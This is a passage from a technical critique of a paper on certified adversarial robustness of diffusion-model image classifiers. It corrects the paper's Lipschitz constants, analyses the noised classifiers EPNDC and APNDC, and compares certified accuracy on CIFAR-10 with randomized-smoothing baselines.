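The value √(2/π) is the right limit for the Gaussian average of a function that ranges from −1 to 1. The limit is half that for a function that ranges from 0 to 1, because the worst case is 1 on the half of the noise that points in the chosen direction and 0 on the other half. The looser value also appears in *GREAT Score* and in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), from which Chen and colleagues took the lemma. They derive the tight value elsewhere in their appendix.

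With the corrections, the Lipschitz constant of the scores becomes

L = (1/T) Σ_t w_t (1/(σ_t√(2π)) + 2/√D)

These errors mostly do not invalidate the experimental results. The experiments certified scores, so the softmax error does not affect them, and the loose Gaussian constant makes their radii smaller than they could be. The missing noise level could make the radii too large only if high noise levels dominate. For CIFAR-10, the spare factor of two in the Gaussian term offsets this error as long as the weighted harmonic mean of the noise levels, Σw_t / Σ(w_t/σ_t), is below about 12. Small values dominate a harmonic mean, and the training weight includes plenty of low noise, so the mean should be far below this limit. Equal weights on evenly spaced levels from 0.5 to 80, the top of the range that Karras and colleagues used to generate images, would give a mean of about 16, and the published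 radii would then be about 16% too large.

The version that uses probabilities needs correcting. Replacing only the softmax constant divides its radii by √2. Also using the tight Gaussian constant makes the radii larger than they were originally when low noise dominates.

With correct constants, certifying the scores always gives a radius at least as large as certifying the probabilities. Dividing by D × T makes the scores nearly equal, and when ten classes have almost the same probability, certifying the probabilities gives about a fifth of the radius that certifying the scores does. Chen and colleagues argue that this division doesn't affect the certificate, because it shrinks the gap and the Lipschitz constant equally. That is true only of the scores, because the softmax that converts them to probabilities is not linear.

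### The radii that result

If p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, the published formula gives its largest possible radius, which Chen and colleagues calculate as about 0.39. This value depends on the weights and noise levels through the average w_t/σ_t, and 0.39 corresponds to an average of about 4.3. It comes from the formula for probabilities. Correcting only the softmax step lowers it to 0.28, and correcting all three constants raises it to roughly 0.55 if low noise dominates.

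The average radii on CIFAR-10 come from the scores:

| Loss weight | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| Training weight | 0.0002 |
| Uniform (1 at every level) | 0.009 |
| Uniform, but zero for noise levels up to 0.5 | 0.156 |

An ordinary image file stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039. The smallest change to such an image is about twenty times larger than the average radius with the training weight, so the average certificate rules out no attack on a stored image. A radius of 0.009 covers changing five of the 3,072 values by one step each. A radius of 0.156 covers about 1,580 such changes, or a shift of 0.7 of a step in every value. Even a radius of 0.156 is a small fraction of the distances that attacks on this classifier seem to need.

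The low radii follow from the formula. Each score lies between −(1/T)Σw_t and 0, so the gap for any image is at most (1/T)Σw_t. With this gap and the published constants, the score version limits the radius on CIFAR-10 to 0.6 times the harmonic mean of the noise levels. For example, if a classifier used only the levels 0.01 and 1, with equal weight, the harmonic mean would be 0.02 and the radius could not exceed 0.012. Dropping the lower level would raise the limit to 0.6.

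The radii for real images are far below these limits, because the difference in error between two labels is only a small part of the error itself. If the right label reduces the average squared error per colour value from 0.011 to 0.010 at σ = 1, the radius is 0.0006.

This makes the figure of 0.156 look surprisingly high. Under the published constants, it requires the average difference in squared error per colour value, multiplied by the harmonic mean of the noise levels, to be about 0.26. Even with a harmonic mean of 12, the right label's squared error would have to be about 0.02 per colour value lower than its closest rival's, when the total variance of CIFAR-10's colour values is only about 0.06. The figure may depend on very high noise levels, in which case the missing factor in step 3 matters, or on a scaling that differs from the one in the theorem. It is worth recomputing before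 anyone relies on it.

### A larger bound is not always more robustness

Changing the weights raised the average radius from 0.0002 to 0.156 without any change to the network. Each noise level adds w_t/σ_t to the Lipschitz constant and w_t times the difference the label makes to the error at that level to the gap. Low noise levels add a lot to the Lipschitz constant because 1/σ_t is large, but they add little to the gap because the label makes little difference to the error. For any one image, the bound is largest when all the weight is on the noise level where σ_t times the difference in error is largest.

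The one-dimensional example in the previous section shows how the bound can move while the classifier's real robustness stays the same. The two class means are +1 and −1, and the input is 0.4. By symmetry, the boundary between the classes lies at 0 for every noise level and every choice of weights, so the true distance to a change of class is always 0.4. The difference in error times σ, which determines the size of the bound, is 1.6σ⁵/(1 + σ²)². It is 0.000016 at σ = 0.1 and 0.4 at σ = 1. Moving all the weight from the first level to the second would multiply a bound of this kind by about 25,000, with no effect on any prediction. (The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the numbers in the example are not confined to the range from 0 to 1.)

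With a real network, reweighting changes the predictions and can make them worse. Uniform weights already lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine percentage points compared with the training weight. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy alongside the radius of 0.156. They warn that a higher lower bound need not mean a higher actual radius, and suggest that emphasizing noisy images could reduce real robustness because the classifier has less image information to use. They report no measurement of this effect. The average radius of 0.0002 for the training weight is also only a lower bound, so it is not evidence that the classifier with that weight is fragile.

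### Measured gradients and the number of pixels

Chen and colleagues also measured how quickly the classifier's output changes in practice. They computed gradients on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 test images and used an optimization method to search for the largest one. Every gradient norm they found was below 0.02. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a proved Lipschitz constant of 1/(2 × 0.39) ≈ 1.3, which is about 64 times 0.02, assuming both figures describe the same weights.

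This suggests that the bound is very loose, but it doesn't provide a better certificate. A search can only show that the maximum gradient is at least as large as the largest value found, so it doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the Lipschitz constant is below 0.02 on this dataset. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, because dividing every score by 1,000 would shrink the gradients without changing any prediction or adversarial example.

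As D grows, the Lipschitz constant approaches a fixed value because 2/√D vanishes. Chen and colleagues describe the constant as "independent of the dimension" and present this as a sign of inherent robustness, but it results from averaging the scores over the D colour values. The Lipschitz constant of the summed error grows in proportion to D, and averaging divides both this constant and the gap between labels by D. The radius is therefore independent of dimension only if the average gap per colour value stays the same as images get larger.

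The radius may well shrink as images get larger. Doubling an image's height and width gives the denoiser four times as many noisy values showing the same picture. This makes the noise easier to remove at a given σ, so the label contributes less. Even a constant L2 radius would protect against a smaller change per colour value in larger images if the attacker spreads the change evenly. A radius of 0.156 allows a change of 0.0028 per colour value on CIFAR-10, but only 0.0004 on a 224 × 224 colour image.

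### Earlier bounds for generative classifiers

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) derived a robustness bound for a generative classifier before Chen and colleagues did. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, they classified handwritten digits with a method they called analysis by synthesis. For each digit class c, they trained a separate variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image G_c(z) of that class. To classify an image, the method searches for the code in each class that best reproduces it, trying 8,000 random codes and refining the best by gradient descent. It then chooses the class with the best score, which combines the squared distance between the image and its reproduction with a penalty for unusual codes.

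The set of images that a class's model can generate does not depend on the input, so if an attacker moves the input by ε, its distance to that set changes by at most ε. Let a be the distance from the input to its reproduction under the correct class, and d the distance to the nearest image that a rival class can generate. The attack can raise the first distance to at most a + ε and lower the second to no less than d − ε. If we ignore the penalty for unusual codes, the prediction cannot change while ε is less than (d − a)/2.

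On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Schott and colleagues obtained an average bound of 0.690, with 99.0% accuracy on clean images. A version that first converted each pixel to black or white had a bound of 0.601. They compare this with an earlier average guarantee of 0.48 for a discriminative network with similar accuracy. The strongest combination of L2 attacks they tried needed a median distance of 2.3, so the 0.690 bound was about a third of that distance. MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, so comparing 0.690 with 0.156 does not show which method is better.

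The formula for this bound requires the true minimum distance d, which gradient descent may miss. If a rival class can generate a closer image than the search found, the calculated radius is too large. Schott and colleagues consider their estimates very tight, because the space of codes is smooth and has few dimensions, and repeated runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same average. But the result is still an estimate of a bound, not a proof for each image. The method also did not extend well to photographs, with a preliminary version reaching only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

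The simple distance argument doesn't apply to diffusion classifiers because they reconstruct the input from a noisy copy of it, so an attacker who changes the input also changes the reconstruction. Chen and colleagues don't have to search for a code, but they do have to account for the worst-case change in the network's output.

A later paper, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), uses a model simple enough to analyse directly. An encoder compresses the image, and the classifier treats each class as roughly Gaussian in the compressed space and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. The resulting closed-form certificate applies to a different kind of generative classifier and does not tighten the bound for diffusion models.

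### One constant everywhere, or a bound at each point

Chen and colleagues' theorem is weak largely because it uses a single Lipschitz constant for all images. The proof assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate along the whole path from the original image to the attacked one. Randomized smoothing has both a global and a pointwise version, and comparing them shows how much this assumption can reduce the certified radius.

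Let p be the share of noisy copies that a classifier assigns to the top class. The share can change at the maximum rate, 1/(σ√(2π)), only where p is 0.5. If p is 0.99, nearly all the noisy copies agree, and shifting them slightly can make only a few disagree. The maximum rate there is about 15 times smaller. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* states a lemma that captures this dependence on p. For σ = 1, the transformed value Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Certifying this value instead of p gives the usual formula for randomized smoothing.

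| Share of votes for the top class | Radius from the global constant | Radius from the pointwise bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.25 | 3.09 |

The table assumes that σ = 1 and that all the remaining votes go to one rival. The two methods agree when the vote is close. As the vote becomes unanimous, the global radius approaches a limit of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, while the pointwise radius is limited only by sampling. Chen and colleagues compare this 1.253 with their own ceiling of 0.39. The comparison is uneven because 1.253 uses the tight Gaussian constant and 0.39 uses the loose one. With the loose constant, the limit for smoothing would be 0.627.

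A pointwise bound for the diffusion classifier itself seems possible, at least in part. The average squared error per colour value at one noise level, e, is a number between 0 and 1, so the same lemma limits its slope according to its size. Adding the effect of the comparison with x gives a limit of

φ(Φ⁻¹(e))/σ + 2√(e/D)

where φ is the standard normal density. For e = 0.01 and σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this is 0.057, compared with 1.67 from the published constants, or about 29 times smaller. The gain would be greatest at low noise, where errors are smallest and the global bound is worst. This is a rough calculation and not a published certificate. A full proof would also have to account for e rising along the attacker's path, since the slope limit rises with it.

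Chen and colleagues examine a different refinement for when the function being smoothed already has a Lipschitz constant. Such a function cannot jump from 0 to 1, so its average is smoother than the general limit guarantees. They conclude that an exact formula for the tighter limit appears infeasible and suggest computing it numerically. However, integration by parts gives an exact formula for σ = 1. If the function has Lipschitz constant K, the maximum slope of its average is K(2Φ(1/(2K)) − 1). For K = 1 this is 0.383 instead of 0.399, so the benefit is small unless the original function is already quite smooth. The refinement doesn't help with a majority vote, because a vote jumps from one class to another.

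Chen and colleagues leave a tighter bound for the original diffusion classifier to future work. They instead obtain the pointwise bound through randomized smoothing, which requires a diffusion classifier that can label noisy images.

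## Classifying noisy images so that randomized smoothing applies

Randomized smoothing gives the base classifier noisy copies of an image, and the plain diffusion classifier has no proper way to score them. The network itself is not the obstacle, since it learned to denoise images at every noise level. The classifier's comparison is what fails, because it needs the clean image x to measure the estimates against. Under smoothing it receives only

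x_τ = x + σ_τ ε

where τ is the index of the diffusion model's noise level that matches the smoothing noise.

Treating x_τ as a clean image causes two problems. First, the network receives the wrong noise level. If σ_τ is 0.25 and the classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total noise is √(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.27, but the classifier gives the network a noise level of 0.1, so the network leaves most of the noise in place. This mismatch hardly matters when the added noise is large. Second, at every noise level, the classifier compares the network's output with x_τ, which still contains the smoothing noise, so removing that noise increases the error even though the network was trained to remove it.

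Chen and colleagues instead estimate how probable the noisy image is under each label, log p(x_τ|y), and apply Bayes' rule as before. This requires an ELBO for noisy images, which they used to build two noised diffusion classifiers, EPNDC ("exact posterior") and APNDC ("approximated posterior"). The two differ mainly in what they compare the network's estimates with.

### The ELBO of a noisy image

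The derivation follows the one for clean images but starts partway along the forward process. Stopping the generation of images at level τ gives the model's distribution over noisy images, p(x_τ|y), and the ELBO averages over paths that the forward process creates by adding more noise to x_τ:

log p(x_τ|y) = log E[p(x_τ, …, x_T|y) / q(x_{τ+1}, …, x_T|x_τ)] ≥ E[log of the same ratio]

Here q is the forward process and E is the average over its paths. Factoring both distributions into single steps splits the bound into three parts:

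log p(x_τ|y) ≥ E log p(x_τ|x_{τ+1}, y) − Σ_t E KL(q(x_t|x_{t+1}, x_τ) ‖ p(x_t|x_{t+1}, y)) − KL(q(x_T|x_τ) ‖ p(x_T))

The sum runs from t = τ + 1 to T − 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The last part compares pure noise with pure noise and is the same for every label, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The first part depends on the label, but Chen and colleagues put it into the constant. This has little effect, because with closely spaced noise levels the first part has about as much influence as one extra term in a long sum.

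There are two differences from the clean-image bound. The sum starts at τ + 1, because nothing less noisy than x_τ enters the calculation. The posterior q(x_t|x_{t+1}, x_τ), which describes the slightly less noisy image x_t when x_{t+1} is known, is also conditioned on the noisy input x_τ instead of the clean image. (The theorem as printed starts the sum at τ, where its weight would divide by zero. The proof and the algorithm both start at τ + 1.)

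Both distributions in each KL term are Gaussian. The centre of the posterior is a weighted average of the input and the noisier image:

A_t = [(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) x_τ + (σ_t² − σ_τ²) x_{t+1}] / (σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²)

The centre of the model's distribution has the network's estimate in place of x_τ:

B_t(y) = [(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) + σ_t² x_{t+1}] / σ_{t+1}²

Chen and colleagues' bound, up to a constant, is then minus the sum of w_t^(τ) E‖A_t − B_t(y)‖², with the weight

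w_t^(τ) = (σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²) / (2(σ_t² − σ_τ²)(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²))

This weight is one over twice the variance of the posterior, but the KL formula for Gaussians divides by the variance of the second distribution, here the model's. The two variances are equal for a clean input but not for a noisy one. The first version of *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) left the model's variance open, so it could be set to match the posterior's. The later version fixes it at the clean-image value, which makes the published weight too large near τ. If the variances σ_t² are evenly spaced, the weight is about twice what it should be at the first level above τ and about 10% too large at the tenth. The error is small when there are hundreds of levels.

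### EPNDC

EPNDC uses this bound as the score for each label. Given a noisy image x_τ:

1. For each noise level above τ, add more Gaussian noise to x_τ, with variance σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ², to obtain x_{t+1}.
2. Compute the posterior centre A_t. This needs no network and is the same for every label.
3. Run the denoiser on x_{t+1} once per label and compute B_t(y).
4. Multiply ‖A_t − B_t(y)‖² by the weight and add up the results over the noise levels.
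5. Apply a softmax to the negative totals and return the label with the largest value.

The printed listings of both EPNDC and APNDC omit the minus sign in the last step, so anyone who implemented them literally would select the worst label.

The formulas for A_t and B_t obscure how similar EPNDC is to the plain classifier. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives

A_t − B_t(y) = ((σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²)/σ_{t+1}²) · (r − h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y))

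where

r = x_τ − (σ_τ²/(σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²)) (x_{t+1} − x_τ)

EPNDC therefore measures an ordinary denoising error, with r as the target because the clean image is unavailable. When the noise levels are closely spaced, combining the factor in front with w_t^(τ) gives the same ELBO weight as in the clean case, 1/σ³ per unit of σ.

The target r is the clean image plus noise that is independent of the noise in x_{t+1}. This is because r is x_τ minus a multiple of the newly added noise, chosen to cancel the correlation. The network therefore cannot predict the noise in r from its input. Averaged over all noise draws, that noise adds the same amount to every label's error, so it does not affect the comparison between labels.

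The effect does not average out completely for a single noisy image. The noise in r has a standard deviation of σ_τσ/√(σ² − σ_τ²) per colour value, where σ is the noise level of the network's input. With σ_τ = 0.25, this is 0.26 at σ = 1, 0.29 at σ = 0.5 and 0.91 at σ = 0.26. Even at σ = 1, the noise variance of 0.067 is slightly larger than the total variance of CIFAR-10's colour values. If two labels give the estimates h_a and h_b, the noise in r randomly shifts the difference between their errors. The standard deviation of this shift is 2‖h_a − h_b‖ times that of the noise in r. When the labels' true errors are close, the shift can determine which label gets the vote.

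The earlier one-dimensional example provides a check on the bound. Its two classes have means +1 and −1 and variance 1. Suppose the noisy input is 0.4 and σ_τ = 1. The noisy classes then have variance 2, and the true difference in log-likelihood is 2 × 0.4/2 = 0.4. Integrating the weighted difference in error from σ = 1 upwards also gives 0.4, so with a perfect denoiser the bound gives the exact difference here. If 0.4 had been a clean value, the difference would have been 0.8, twice as large, because the clean classes have half the variance.

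### Weights for EPNDC

EPNDC has the same weighting problem as the plain diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues compared five weights on 512 CIFAR-10 test images at σ_τ = 0.25, using the diffusion model from Karras and colleagues:

| Loss weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Derived weight, set to zero for noise levels up to 1 | 82.8% |
| Normalized weight | 81.6% |
| Linear weight, set to zero for noise levels up to 0.5 | 77.0% |
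| Derived weight | 67.5% |
| Linear weight | 43.8% |

Removing the lower noise levels from the derived weight adds 15 percentage points, or about 78 images. A similar cut to the linear weight adds 33 points. The difference between the first two rows is only six images and could easily be due to chance.

The normalized weight divides each squared distance ‖A_t − B_t‖² by a squared distance of the same form. The printed formula has no label in it, so the divisor is presumably the same for all labels and gives each noise level a similar influence on the total. Dividing each error by itself, as a literal reading implies, would give all labels the same score. If the divisor is shared, a weight chosen without the likelihood derivation does about as well as the best version of the derived weight.

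Chen and colleagues write in one appendix that the derived weight performed worst and in another that it was more effective than the alternatives. Both claims conflict with the table. It is also unclear whether "derived" refers to w_t^(τ) itself or to the version rescaled towards the training weight that they discuss just before the table.

The noise in the target r may partly explain why cutting the lower levels helps. Both this noise and the ELBO weight are largest just above σ_τ, and the weight is 57 times higher at σ = 0.26 than at σ = 1. But the target noise has almost reached its minimum by σ = 0.5, and the most successful cut removes everything up to σ = 1, so the network's own errors at low noise, which seemed to hurt the plain classifier, probably matter too. If the derived weight is the ELBO weight, the same network did better on noisy images, where the levels below 0.25 drop out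 automatically, than on clean ones, where it reached 44.53%.

For clean images, Chen and colleagues replace the ELBO weight w_t with the training weight. They consider a direct replacement inappropriate for noisy images, because w_t^(τ) is a different quantity from w_t, so they multiply w_t^(τ) by the ratio of the training weight to w_t. Another way to carry the training weight over gives the same weights for clean images but different ones for noisy images, and they conclude that deriving an optimal weight seems infeasible.

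Rewriting the error in terms of r makes their choice look more natural. For closely spaced levels, multiplying by the ratio amounts to applying the training weight to ‖h − r‖², just as the plain classifier applies it to ‖h − x‖². That does not make the weight optimal, because the training weight does not account for the noise in r.

They also tried to learn the weight from data, but this was difficult because the squared distances had high variance, as one would expect from such a noisy target. Learning still took too much time when they described the weight by a smooth curve with fewer parameters.

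### APNDC

APNDC replaces the noisy target with a denoised image. Its steps are:

1. Run the denoiser once on x_τ without a class label. The result, x̂ = h(x_τ, σ_τ), serves as the clean image.
2. At each noise level above τ, form a noisier image x_t.
3. Run the denoiser on x_t once per label.
4. Compute ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x̂‖² for each label, multiply by the loss weight w_t and add up the results.
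5. Apply a softmax to the negative totals and return the label with the largest value.

The classifier chooses the label whose estimates stay closest to x̂. Since the forward process only adds noise, knowing x̂ as well as x_τ does not change the distribution of x_t, so Chen and colleagues add x̂ to the posterior. They then remove x_τ, and only this step is an approximation. The remaining posterior is that of a clean image, which gives the usual denoising error with x̂ as the target. In the notation used for EPNDC, this replaces r with x̂.

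APNDC also makes the weight easier to choose. Its error has the same form as the training loss, so the training weight can directly replace the ELBO weight. Chen and colleagues list the lack of theory for EPNDC's weight as one of the problems that APNDC addresses.

Distance from x̂ contains information about the class because an ideal denoiser without a label outputs the average of the class-conditional estimates, each weighted by the probability of its class given x_τ. Suppose only "cat" and "dog" are plausible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Then x̂ lies one fifth of the way from the cat estimate to the dog estimate, so it is closer to the estimate for the more probable class. This reasoning applies most directly just above τ, where x_t is nearly the same as x_τ if x_t is made by adding the extra noise to x_τ.

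With more than two classes, the closest estimate can belong to the wrong class. If three classes have estimates of −1, 0 and +1, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, their average is 0, so the class with a probability of 0.10 has the smallest error at that noise level. Higher noise levels also contribute to the score and may correct the choice, but the approximation does not guarantee it.

### Where the extra noise goes

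Step 2 does not specify which image receives the extra noise, and Chen and colleagues describe this in two incompatible ways. In a remark in the main text, they add noise to x_τ. In their bound for APNDC, they instead draw x_t by adding noise to the denoised image x̂, and they likewise write in the appendix that APNDC first denoises the input and then adds noise back. The algorithm listing does not define x_t.

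The two descriptions diverge during the derivation of APNDC, which starts from EPNDC's bound. In that bound, the noisier images are made by adding noise to x_τ. Approximating the posterior changes the target but not the distribution of these images, so noise should still be added to x_τ. Chen and colleagues then equate the simplified expression with the ELBO for noisy copies of x̂, which is correct only if the noise is added to x̂.

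Whether noise is added to x_τ or to x̂ determines how much information the network receives about the original photograph. Adding noise with variance σ_t² − σ_τ² to x_τ gives a valid noisy copy of the photograph, with total noise level σ_t. If noise with variance σ_t² is added to x̂ instead, the network receives a noisy copy of the denoiser's reconstruction, which still has the denoiser's errors, such as lost or invented details.

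In the one-dimensional example, with a noisy input of 0.4 and σ_τ = 1, the unlabelled denoiser returns x̂ ≈ 0.30. With the ELBO weight, adding noise to x̂ gives a difference in score of 0.30, and adding it to x_τ gives 0.26, while the correct value is 0.40. Both versions choose the right class but understate the evidence for it. The understatement doesn't affect smoothing, because each vote records only the label. The example is too simple to show which version would work better on photographs. Readers can check the code released by Chen and colleagues to see which version produced the published results.

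### Is APNDC an ensemble?

Chen and colleagues describe APNDC as functionally equivalent to an ensemble that averages the scores of many EPNDC classifiers. The first version of their paper describes it as an average over all noisy samples derived from one image. They say the ensemble adds almost no computation because it needs only one extra network evaluation, the unlabelled pass that produces x̂.

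This holds if the noise goes onto x̂. Take many noisy copies of x̂ at level τ, run EPNDC on each, and average the scores. EPNDC's target for each copy is x̂ plus noise that is independent of the network's input. Averaging over all the copies therefore gives

E‖h − r‖² = E‖h − x̂‖² + a term that is the same for every label

The right-hand side is APNDC's error plus a term that cancels when labels are compared. The weights also agree in the limit of closely spaced noise levels, so the equivalence becomes exact. APNDC computes the average over the target noise analytically, whereas an actual ensemble would have to estimate it by sampling.

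However, the members of this ensemble are noisy copies of x̂, not of the original photograph. If the denoiser makes an ambiguous animal look more like a dog, every copy contains the same mistake. An ensemble works best when its members make different errors, so averaging here removes the randomness from adding noise but not the error in x̂.

If the noise goes onto x_τ, APNDC gives the network the same inputs as EPNDC and compares the outputs with a cleaner target, x̂, so it is not an ensemble of this kind. This could also make the votes more consistent, because x̂ should be much closer to the photograph than r is. But the errors in x̂ are no longer independent of the network's input, since both depend on x_τ, and this introduces some bias.

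With 100 noise levels, the two methods have almost the same accuracy on clean images (89.1% for EPNDC and 89.5% for APNDC), but at radius 0.5 APNDC certifies 68.8% of images and EPNDC certifies 60.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this gap comes from EPNDC's imperfect weight and the ensemble effect. The results are consistent with a reduction in noise, which would make votes more lopsided without often changing which class wins, but they do not separate this from the effect of the weight.

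### Denoising first and then classifying

A simpler alternative is to denoise x_τ and give the result to the plain diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues use this as a baseline, which they call DiffPure+DC. It resembles the denoised smoothing of Carlini and colleagues, with a diffusion classifier instead of a separately trained network at the end. The following comparison assumes that the baseline denoises in a single pass:

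| Method | Image that receives extra noise | Target for the estimates | Noise levels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | Clean image x | x | All |
| EPNDC | x_τ | Noisy target r | Above τ |
| APNDC, as in the remark | x_τ | Denoised image x̂ | Above τ |
| APNDC, as in the bound | x̂ | x̂ | Above τ |
| Denoise, then classify | x̂ | x̂ | All |

Chen and colleagues remark that APNDC differs from this baseline by using only the noise levels above τ and by adding noise to x_τ. If the experiments followed the bound rather than this description, the only difference is that APNDC leaves out the lower noise levels.

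That removal could matter a great deal. The denoised image x̂ is close to an average of plausible clean images, so it is smoother than a real photograph. At a noise level of 0.05, the classifier would compare the labels on fine detail, but smoothing noise of 0.25 has already hidden most of that detail in the photograph. The fine detail in x̂ therefore comes largely from the denoiser, and comparing labels on it adds errors and little evidence. Noise above σ_τ, however, hides much of the difference between x̂ and a real image.

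At radius 0.5, the baseline's certified accuracy is 53.1%, compared with 68.8% for APNDC with 100 noise levels. Chen and colleagues present this gap as evidence that their theory is useful in practice. The theory does predict that the sum should start above τ. But EPNDC also improved greatly when they removed further levels that the theory includes, so the benefit may come mainly from avoiding low noise, whatever the reason. Running the baseline with only the levels above τ would show how much of the gap this explains. They also do not specify the baseline's number of denoising steps, which could contribute to the gap.

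### Why approximations do not invalidate the certificate

The derivation of APNDC drops a term that depends on the label, substitutes one posterior for another, and treats a lower bound as a likelihood. In practice, the classifier also evaluates only some of the noise levels. These approximations do not affect the validity of the certified radius.

The smoothing proof uses only the base classifier's vote counts, not its internal workings. The certificates would therefore be valid even if the base classifier labelled images by their average colour, though few of them would be useful.

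A loose ELBO therefore reduces accuracy. If the approximation makes APNDC mislabel some noisy copies, the true class receives fewer votes. Its share might fall from 0.99 to 0.90, which reduces the radius at σ_τ = 0.5 from 1.16 to 0.64, before allowing for sampling error. If another class wins, the certifier may certify the wrong label. In either case, the proved radius is correct for the winning label.

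The Lipschitz certificate for the plain classifier is more fragile, because an error in one of its constants can make the radius too large. An error in EPNDC's weight, such as using the wrong variance, only changes the base classifier slightly, and smoothing still validly certifies the changed classifier.

The certificate does rely on a few conditions:

- The base classifier must receive only x_τ. An implementation that reused the clean image x to create the noisier copies or to score the labels would break the proof, because its output would no longer depend on the noisy image alone.
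- The noise must be Gaussian with the stated standard deviation, and the certifier must draw it independently for each vote.
- The deployed system must use the same base classifier as the certifier, including the same weights and number of noise levels. Reducing the number of levels to save time creates a different classifier, which needs its own votes.

Chen and colleagues compared EPNDC's weights on the same 512-image subset they used to measure certified accuracy. Each image's radius is still valid for the chosen weight, but the reported accuracy may be slightly higher than it would be on new images.

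### Randomness inside the base classifier

EPNDC and APNDC draw their own random noise to form the noisier images x_t, so the same x_τ can receive different labels on different runs. Smoothing is usually described with a deterministic base classifier, but the proof can handle a random one without new mathematics.

The base classifier's internal noise can be treated as extra pixels. The input becomes the image followed by a long list of zeros, and smoothing adds Gaussian noise to all of it. The base classifier rescales the noisy extra values and uses them wherever it would have drawn its own noise. This makes it a deterministic function of the longer input, so the standard theorem applies. An attacker can change only the real pixels, so an attack has the same L2 norm in the longer input as in the image, and the radius is unchanged.

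The vote count also remains valid if each vote uses fresh internal noise. Every vote is then an independent trial with the same probability of choosing the top class, as the Clopper–Pearson interval requires. This probability averages over both the smoothing noise and the internal noise.

Internal randomness can still change the size of the radius. Suppose the classifier always labels 80% of the noisy copies correctly and labels the other 20% correctly half of the time. The true class then has a share of 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.64 at σ_τ = 0.5. With more internal averaging, the classifier would label each of the uncertain copies consistently. If it labeled them all incorrectly, the share would fall to 0.80 and the radius to 0.42. If it labeled them all correctly, the share would rise to 1 and only sampling would limit the radius.

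Fixing the internal noise once and reusing it for every vote is also valid, but it certifies a different classifier. The certificate then holds only for that set of random numbers, so the deployed system must use the same set at prediction time.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the majority vote of EPNDC or APNDC over noisy copies of an image, not to the plain diffusion classifier's label or to APNDC's label for a single noisy copy. An attacker might therefore change either of those labels with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius.

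Chen and colleagues recommend the plain diffusion classifier over both noised versions for practical use. They argue that it is probably more robust because it can use lightly noised images for accuracy and heavily noised ones to mask an attack. EPNDC and APNDC use only images at least as noisy as x_τ. This restriction is most harmful for small images with many possible classes, where Chen and colleagues warn that even a little noise can make the whole image unclassifiable. Their argument is plausible, but a user who follows the advice gives up the smoothing certificate and has only the much weaker Lipschitz bound.

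## Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested their noised diffusion classifiers by certifying 512 test images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from ImageNet, after shrinking the ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels. They used Cohen and colleagues' smoothing procedure with noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. For the vote, they used 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 of each ImageNet image, a tenth as many as they report for rival methods. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, so 512 images should produce fewer than one false certificate on average.

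### Results on CIFAR-10

The strongest competing methods either use denoised smoothing with a diffusion model or train networks specially for smoothing. In the first group, Carlini and colleagues denoise each noisy copy once, whereas *DensePure* (2022) uses the same two networks but denoises each copy 40 times with fresh randomness and takes the most common label. In the second group, SmoothAdv, the method from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trains on adversarial examples, while Boosting and DRT combine several networks.

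The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each radius. "Denoise, then classify" is Chen and colleagues' DiffPure+DC baseline. The figures for the specially trained networks come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Extra training data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | No | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | No | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
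| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | No | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Denoise, then classify | No | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| *DensePure* | Yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| SmoothAdv | Yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Boosting | No | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| DRT | No | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 |

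APNDC with 1,000 noise levels has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At radius 1.0, all three specially trained methods score slightly higher. Using 100 noise levels instead of 1,000 lowers APNDC's certified accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the radius.

EPNDC's certified accuracy drops much faster as the radius grows. It is 5.5 points below the denoise-then-classify baseline at 0.75 and 1.2 points below at 1.0. Chen and colleagues write that the methods from their theory "significantly surpass" this baseline. That is true of APNDC at every radius, but EPNDC, despite its more exact derivation, surpasses this simple heuristic only at 0.25 and 0.5.

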